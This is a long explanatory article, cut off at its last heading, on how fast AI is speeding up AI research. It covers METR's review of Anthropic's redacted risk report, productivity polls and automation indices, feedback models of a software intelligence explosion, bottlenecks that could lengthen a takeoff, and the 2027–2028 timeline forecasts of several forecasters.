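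The choice of baseline matters because Anthropic uses a similar comparison in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. One threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A speedup of 1.4 times would fall well short of that doubling, but 1.9 times is close enough that a small change in method could determine whether the threshold is met. Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks it already has. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the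 company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could then disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The cuts included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

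Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR is worried about. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that the exact speed-up was hard to determine, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

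McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a description of a new training technique, which a rival could copy, but weaker for summary figures. A rival would learn little about how to train a model from an estimate of how much AI had sped up each stage of training, yet the published version contains no such estimates. Safety and commercial interest also favour the same redactions here, so an outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular case. At the time, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

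Brinsa objects that METR controlled the methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. He wants an audit that a second team could repeat. He also objects to the delay, because if a model helps to build its successor, the months between an internal advance and its disclosure may be the last chance for outsiders to influence what happens next. Thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there was no other way to get the assessment. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Other critics questioned the company's motives, according to The Indian Express, and called it contradictory for a leading advocate of AI safety to be speeding towards a dangerous threshold.

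METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the relevant period, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR has therefore not confirmed Anthropic's estimate that safety work received about 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July.

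Later assessments may reveal more. In October, under a separate agreement described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. The redacted design details could still include some of the causes of the speed-up.

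### Why twelvefold productivity is not twelvefold progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model in October said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

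Even if every answer were accurate, the company's models wouldn't improve 12 times as fast. Suppose a research team spends five working days preparing an experiment and studying the results, and the experiment itself runs on the company's chips for another five days. If AI makes the team 12 times as productive, the team's share of the work falls from five days to less than half a day, but the experiment still runs for five. The whole cycle falls from ten days to about 5.4, so the team completes experiments 1.85 times as fast, and further gains in its productivity could never raise that above twice as fast.

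Experiments are also only one source of better models. Suppose half of each year's progress comes from methods that the team discovers and half from training larger models on more chips. If the team discovers methods 1.85 times as fast and the growth in chips stays the same, the company's overall progress is (0.5 × 1.85) + 0.5, or about 1.4 times as fast as before, even though every researcher had a twelvefold gain.

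This example leaves out what a team can do while an experiment runs. It can use the extra time to design better experiments or to learn from smaller ones which ideas are worth testing, so labour can partly replace chips. The result also depends heavily on how much of the work needs chips. If the team's work took nine of the ten days and the chips' work took one, the same twelvefold gain would make experiments 5.7 times as fast and overall progress 3.4 times as fast. Even accurate polls could therefore be a poor guide to how much AI is speeding up research.

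The example also helps test METR's estimate. The team would have to discover methods three times as fast for overall progress to double while the contribution from larger training runs stays the same. It can't do this if chips take up half of every cycle and it keeps running the same kind of experiments. If METR is right about the doubling and about AI's share of it, either Anthropic's researchers can make up for much of the shortage of chips, or better methods account for much more than half of the company's progress.

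Records of what employees produce are less subjective than polls, but they have a similar problem. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree with him.

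How much AI is speeding up research depends on whether extra code can make up for other kinds of work. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking and discussion to be useful, she can at most double her output, however fast coding becomes, and she has little reason to produce eight times as much code. Producing that much might be worthwhile if code can partly replace the other work, for example by letting her try five designs instead of thinking carefully and choosing one. Under a standard formula in which both kinds of work matter equally and each can partly replace the other, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output (the square root of eight). If half of that code is padding, output only doubles.

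A commenter on Kwa's note described a milder version of this on their own team. AI let the team test more product ideas at lower cost, but they found good ideas about as often as before.

"12 times as productive" has no agreed meaning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under this definition, the company would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI helped that much. An employee answering a quick poll may instead be thinking of the tasks that AI helps with most.

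In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had made them about three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed grows more than value because people use AI partly for work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR doubted even these value estimates. Also in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report because of the survey's small sample and question wording. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

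### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that AI carries out, which avoids asking people how productive they feel. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Work at this level rose from less than 1% of the total in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area measured.

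The increase from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but it doesn't mean that research became 26 times as fast. Suppose the percentages are shares of the human time that the work used to take. If AI now does 26% of the work with no human time, and the rest takes as long as before, the staff's output rises by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. If AI also doubles the speed of the roughly 64% on which it collaborates, the factor becomes about 2.4. Most of the gain in this example comes from assistance, which fits what researchers told METR. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people still have to give instructions and check the results.

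Anthropic acknowledges that the index has weaknesses. Companies have no common method for measuring automation, and using AI to rate AI's work could bias the results. The percentage could also rise without any change in the models' abilities if staff delegated more to them. The index is still useful for tracking how Anthropic works, particularly if other companies publish similar figures.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in September 2026, when it announced it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. The company later reported a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, which suggests the system is rather unreliable. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

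Kirgis and colleagues tested a more demanding kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models. The study also asked agents to work alone, while Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. AI that fails this test could still speed up research considerably, because a researcher can supply the judgement the agents lacked and leave the engineering to them.

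METR found a similar division of labour inside Anthropic. In October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers there described "signs of life", early results that made them think such contributions could come soon.

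## What decides how long a takeoff lasts?

Once AI does most AI research, each improvement gives a company more research labour but also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. The length of takeoff depends mainly on which effect is stronger. If the added labour slightly outweighs the growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating and takeoff could last a year or two. If it falls slightly short, the same amount of progress could take most of a decade. Estimates from past progress disagree about which effect is stronger. Scarce chips, long training runs and slow physical tests could lengthen takeoff in either case.

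### The feedback equation

Economists often assume that the rate of technological progress depends on how much research people do and how hard new ideas have become to find. For AI software, a standard version of this model is

rate of progress = d × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of the software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do running the best available AI. If A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. R is the amount of research labour, and d is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a staff of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage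 falls as the software gets better.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, R grows in proportion to A, because better software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives

rate of progress = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The constant k now includes the number of chips. If p is exactly 1, the software improves exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, there is a software intelligence explosion, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before even though no chips or researchers are added.

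Suppose λ is 0.7. If β is 0.9, p is 0.8 and ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour can make up for. If β is 0.5, p is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

### How long ten doublings take

As an invented example, suppose the first doubling after AI takes over the research takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before it. At p = 1.2, that factor is 0.87, so the second doubling takes three and a half months and the tenth takes just over one month.

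| p | Five doublings (32 times) | Ten doublings (1,024 times) | Twenty doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27 months | 81 months | 34 years |
| 1.0 | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.2 | 15 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| 1.5 | 11 months | 13 months | 14 months |

If takeoff consists of ten doublings, it lasts almost seven years at p = 0.8 and less than two at p = 1.2. A modest change in p, which is uncertain, is therefore enough to turn a slow takeoff into a medium-speed one, even though the curve is smooth in both cases. The difference would be hard to see early, because the second doubling takes 4.6 months in the slow case and 3.5 in the medium-speed one, and nobody can yet measure AI progress precisely enough to be sure of a one-month difference.

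Nobody knows how many doublings separate AI that matches human researchers from AI that far exceeds them. The table shows that this number matters a great deal if p is below 1 and very little if p is well above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and had others review the guesses. One of them later agreed, in reply to a comment on the post, that it was fair to say their range was too narrow and should have given more weight to very dramatic explosions.

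Doing more work is also different from being more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that such models describe an explosion of labour, since they count how many researchers of human ability the chips can run. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do some of both.

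### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report models this feedback across the whole AI industry, using sixteen main parameters and about fifty lesser ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the model, investors spend more as AI becomes more impressive, while AI speeds up work on software and chips. The model ranks AI systems by the "effective compute" used to train them, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the software's efficiency. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, and most likely about 10,000 times.

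His median estimate for that passage was three years, and he gave roughly a 25% chance that it would take less than a year and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. In his simulations, AI's help shortened the passage by a factor of about two and a half, so without that help it would have taken more than seven years.

Astral Codex Ten quotes a sample calculation that shows why Davidson expected the next stage, from human level to superintelligence, to take only one to 12 months. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. It also assumes that by the time AI reaches human level, the easy ideas have been used up and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But a company that used a tenth of its training chips to run copies of the AI would have 100 million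 AI researchers, who would finish the work in about two weeks, which the calculation rounds up to a month.

In the worked example, a first doubling of one month instead of four would cut every figure in the table to a quarter, so the starting speed matters as much as p does. But the calculation assumes 100 million researchers can divide the work perfectly and never wait for an experiment. Astral Codex Ten found that the explosion disappeared from Davidson's model if extra researchers added almost nothing, or if bottlenecks dominated completely. The blog considered both settings out of line with ordinary economic data, but noted that 100 million workers without bodies would be a new situation. The explosion also disappeared under the model's "conservative" settings, even with those two values restored.

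Parts of the model are out of date. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's importance in about 2034, and his median simulation reached human-level AI in the early 2040s. The feedback mechanism doesn't depend on those dates, and later researchers have focused on estimating its strength.

### What past progress implies

Researchers most commonly estimate the feedback's strength by measuring how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Economists call this number the returns to research. It equals λ / β in the equation, so returns above 1 mean that p is above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares efficiency growth in several fields of AI with growth in research effort, and concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

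*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) compares a new estimate with published ones, including one from a study of computer chess by Erdil and colleagues and two by Ho and Whitfill. The last column of the following table gives a rough conversion into the terms of the worked example. It assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that no work is duplicated (λ = 1), in which case p = 2 − 1/returns.

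| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 82 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 33 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 25 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 23 months |
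| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 14 months |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 | 10 to 40 months |

Most of the central values lead to a medium-speed takeoff, but the ranges are wide, which makes a firm forecast difficult. Ten doublings would take more than a thousand years at the bottom of Tadepalli's range and about a year at the top. Duplicated work brings the results closer together. If λ is 0.5 and the returns stay the same, the central values from 0.83 to 1.89 give 56 to 21 months instead of 82 to 14.

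All of these estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research and companies were rapidly buying chips. If some of the efficiency gains came from running more experiments on more chips, the returns to labour alone are lower than estimated in the table.

### Why AI needs to be both cheaper and more capable

In the feedback equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

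Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on research tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. An intelligence explosion needs returns above one for both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research, as in Amdahl's law. Capability gains alone spread the work of a fixed set of chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

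The evidence on efficiency is mainly how fast the cost of running a model with a given score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, after adjusting for better hardware. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates from model training and puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

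The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. This gives returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. So capability probably improves fast enough, and efficiency is borderline.

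When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37% of draws, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. A more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on yearly efficiency growth, which is poorly measured, with estimates from about 9% to more than threefold. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

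The estimate of capability returns may depend on whether one uses the 50% or the 80% time horizon. Tadepalli argues that the choice makes no difference, because METR finds that both grow at the same rate. But in the rough calculation from OpenAI's records of real research tasks, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months and the 80% horizon about every year and a half. The first rate would make the returns about 3, and the second would make them about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. If AI has to be reliable before it can take over a research task, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

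Tadepalli's model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not the computing power that companies need for training and experiments. This omission makes an explosion look easier than it may be. The model doesn't cover the full automation of research, and it treats AI with better judgement than any human as merely a more efficient worker. Those two simplifications probably make an explosion look harder.

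Tom Cunningham and eight other economists reached a similarly open conclusion in a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement. They break the feedback into separate effects and add up the strength of each. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the nine, says the least certain effect is how much the discovery of better algorithms would speed up as models become more capable. The paper considers many reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. The two economists don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration, though they call their numerical estimates a loose first draft.

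### Why acceleration need not reach infinity

Taken literally, the feedback equation gives an impossible result whenever p is above 1. At p = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 31 months, after which the software would be infinitely good. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual view is that the equation describes part of the takeoff well but stops being accurate before that point.

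Ord's August 2026 paper shows that software quality can grow faster than exponentially without a singularity, meaning without reaching infinity in a finite time. One way is for the rate of progress to be proportional to A × log A, where A is the quality of the software. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. It would require a narrow coincidence, because a slightly stronger effect would produce a singularity.

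A more general reason is that each trip round the feedback loop takes time. A company has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before that model can help design the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of trips fit into any given period. Each trip adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is also finite.

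A singularity would require the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord recounts a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computer speeds double in two years, AI researchers running on the faster computers produce the next doubling in one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so this loop would soon run out of improvements.

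In a scenario Ord finds plausible, AI progress starts as exponential growth at human speed. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth accelerates. The acceleration ends when generation times can fall no further. Progress then becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off.

A minimum generation time can lengthen takeoff considerably. In the worked example with p = 1.5, the fourth doubling takes six weeks and the tenth takes five days. If each doubling needs one trip round the loop, and each trip takes at least two months, ten doublings take 23 months instead of 13, the same as with p = 1.2 and no minimum. The effect would be smaller if one trip could produce several doublings.

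Early measurements can't show which course progress will follow, because whether there is a singularity depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet. Ord shows that a measure of AI could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and continue this pattern forever without producing a singularity, though many people would conclude from those three months that one was coming.

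Takeoff could be fast and dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, every year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### Training runs

Companies today spend much of the generation time on the training run. Eth and Davidson accept that training a system from scratch takes months, but they find possible workarounds. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, so a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the run and the rest to improve the model.

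Suppose a training run takes three months and the company devotes a fifth of each doubling in efficiency to shortening it. After ten doublings, the run takes a quarter as long, or about three weeks, and the effective compute that goes into the model has risen 256-fold. Progress would be somewhat slower than if the company had used all its gains to improve the model, but training time wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

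Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Ord's examples of feedback loops include an AI that adjusts its own existing network and one that improves the tools around it. These loops are much shorter than a full training run, but it is unclear how far they can improve a model before companies need to train a new one. If the answer is not very far, the time a full run takes determines the pace of the takeoff.

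### Experiments on a limited number of chips

Experiments may be a tighter limit than training, because a thousand times as many AI researchers would have far more experiments to run than the chips allow. How much this matters depends on how far more thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if labour can't replace chips at all and rises as replacing them becomes easier.

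Suppose labour and chips matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies the labour by 1,000 while the number of chips stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is zero, research output doesn't rise. If it is 0.5, output roughly doubles, and adding more labour can't raise it past double. If it is 1, output rises 32-fold, and if it is 2, about 266-fold.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of an economic model, and Tadepalli describes the estimates as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution. The estimates are therefore consistent with almost any outcome in the example, from no gain to a very large one. The data also come from years when companies had far less research labour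 than AI might supply, so even a precise estimate might not hold in a takeoff.

Eth and Davidson expect experiments to need less compute as algorithms improve. In their summary of the paper, they note that this has happened before and suggest that companies could keep speeding up both experiments and training runs. If doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments that the same chips can run, experiments could keep up with the growth in AI labour.

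That works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed quality, such as training many copies of a small model, but not if they have to test each idea at full scale. A full-scale test that takes a tenth of the company's chips for a month will still take that much after the algorithms improve, because the company uses the better algorithms to train a better model with the same resources. Adding AI researchers therefore doesn't increase the number of these tests the company can run. The researchers could choose better tests and learn more from each one, but there is no good evidence of how much that would help.

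METR saw no convincing evidence that computing power would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But Anthropic buys more chips every year, so this is weak evidence of how research would go if AI labour grew much faster than the supply of chips.

### Physical tests and chip factories

Physical constraints slow a takeoff the most. Astral Codex Ten compares a superintelligent AI to someone who takes the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with complete understanding and willing helpers, that person would need centuries to build the coal, steel, aluminium and microchip industries that the plane requires. Optimists reply that a sufficiently clever AI would find shortcuts, such as adapting existing machines or engineering microorganisms, and people can't easily judge what something much cleverer than them would find.

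*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) studied this limit with a simulation in which agents of different intelligence search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes every agent the same time. When each test took 100 times as long, as physical experiments might compared with digital ones, even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed about 95 times as long to finish. A superintelligent agent was up to nine times as fast as an ordinary one.

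These results mostly follow from the assumptions. If tests take 100 times as long and intelligence can't shorten them, progress will be roughly 100 times slower. Luuk's agents also can't invent a quicker test, or one that settles many questions at once, which is part of what good scientists do. The simulation does show that intelligence can save only the time people now waste on poor hypotheses, not the time needed for the tests themselves.

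Luuk says the need for physical tests is much less of a constraint on purely digital work, which includes most research on AI software. Physical tests would therefore slow progress in medicine, robotics and chip-making more than they would slow the software loop, as in Cotra's fast scenario.

If the software loop stalls, slower loops could take over. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe one in which AI also improves chip technology and another in which it improves the whole chain of production behind AI. They expect these loops to start more gradually but think they could eventually become very fast. They estimate that each loop, including software, could raise effective compute by a factor of 10^20 to 10^30 before reaching physical limits. Ten doublings are only a factor of about 10^3, so on these estimates a takeoff would have plenty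 of room to continue even if an early obstacle delayed it for years.

### Weeks, a few years or a decade

The worked example can show which combinations of assumptions lead to each length of takeoff. Every row shows the time for ten doublings.

| First doubling | p | Shortest possible doubling | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.5 | No limit | 3 weeks |
| 1 month | 0.8 | No limit | 20 months |
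| 4 months | 1.2 | No limit | 23 months |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 0.7 | No limit | 10 years |
| 9 months | 0.9 | No limit | 10 years |

A takeoff of a few weeks needs a very fast start, strong returns and almost nothing to slow it down. In the first row, the tenth doubling takes about seven hours. That would leave no time for a large training run or a full-scale experiment, so the AI would have to find nearly all of its improvements by thinking, running small tests and adjusting itself. This looks unlikely with today's methods, but it would be more plausible with a new and much simpler way of learning, like the one Steven Byrnes expects.

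A takeoff can last months to a few years for several reasons. Returns can be a little above one, or they can be high while training runs or experiments set a minimum time for each step. Returns can even be below one if AI supplies so much labour at the start that the first doublings are very quick. Progress then slows with every doubling, so this is not strictly an intelligence explosion, but AI still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in under two years. Because so many combinations produce a medium-speed takeoff, and most central estimates of returns are close to or somewhat above one, it is the most natural expectation from these models.

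A takeoff of about a decade needs returns clearly below one, or slightly weak returns and a slow start. Tadepalli's estimate of past efficiency growth amounts to one doubling every nine months, so the last row describes a world in which AI takes over the research without speeding it up at first. That could happen if experiments rather than researchers already limit the pace, or if each step needs better chips or physical tests, which AI labour would do little to speed up.

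## What do forecasters expect for 2027 and 2028, and how good is their record?

In November 2026, several forecasters known for studying AI progress closely gave chances of about a third to just over half that AI would take over AI research, or go far beyond it, within roughly a year. A prominent sceptic gave a 10% to 20% chance over three years. Large surveys put human-level AI in the 2030s, the 2040s or later. These forecasts concern different milestones, and some apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

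The newest forecasts come from AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and from two interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026) and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The second is a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, responded to AI Futures Project and Christiano with his own estimate. The broader forecasts come from Metaculus, AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

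| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Apparently the same |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 | None stated |
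| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% for 2027 | None stated |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Software intelligence explosion | 10% to 20% within three years | None stated |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
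| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Same as the experts' | Median 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

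Christiano gives a probability of one in three and Mowshowitz somewhat under a half, but Christiano's forecast is bolder because the outcome he describes requires AI to pass the SAR level and then complete most of a takeoff within the same year.

### The AI Futures revision

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029, the earliest forecast in his group. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by the end of 2027, down from 25%. By 10 November, all the authors thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

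The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI by itself made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what we get if AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later. In August, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance that the speedup from AI would reach 1.7 by November, and his forecast was the group's most aggressive.

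The authors then estimated in several ways when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Main assumption | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | The shares of Anthropic's research that AI assists or leads keep changing as they have | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each additional point keeps raising AI's usefulness in research by a larger factor than the last | July or December 2027 |
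| Labour uplift | Employees' own estimates of their productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | A software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI-attributable acceleration was 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste, labour-uplift and automation-level methods leave out any further acceleration from AI's help, so their dates will be too late if that help keeps growing. Their dates will be too early if the recent pace was temporary or employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

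A simpler calculation from August shows how much the forecast date depends on the starting point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted 1 from the uplift, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumed that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the remainder, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

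With a doubling time of three and a half months, the same calculation gives November 2027. But Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound for the current uplift, and starting from 1.04 with the original doubling time would delay the AC until about spring 2030. The forecast depends less on the doubling time than on how much AI helps programmers today, which is still disputed.

The most complicated method gives the earliest date. It uses the AI Futures Model to simulate many possible futures under different assumptions, then selects those in which acceleration due to AI reached about 1.7 in November. In the median selected simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. That is hard to reconcile with METR's evidence that AI still did badly on work that called for judgement, so the selected simulations may have reached the right acceleration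 for the wrong reason. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May moved the predicted date later, because the typical selected simulation had been accelerating even more steeply than these two figures imply.

The six estimates span about 16 months, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most of the methods depend on Anthropic's test scores, employee polls or ratings of its own work, so an error in those would affect several estimates at once. In August, the authors found it somewhat encouraging that three methods gave similar dates for an AC. Three months later, they were investigating why their model had been wrong. They call that analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

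### Christiano's forecast

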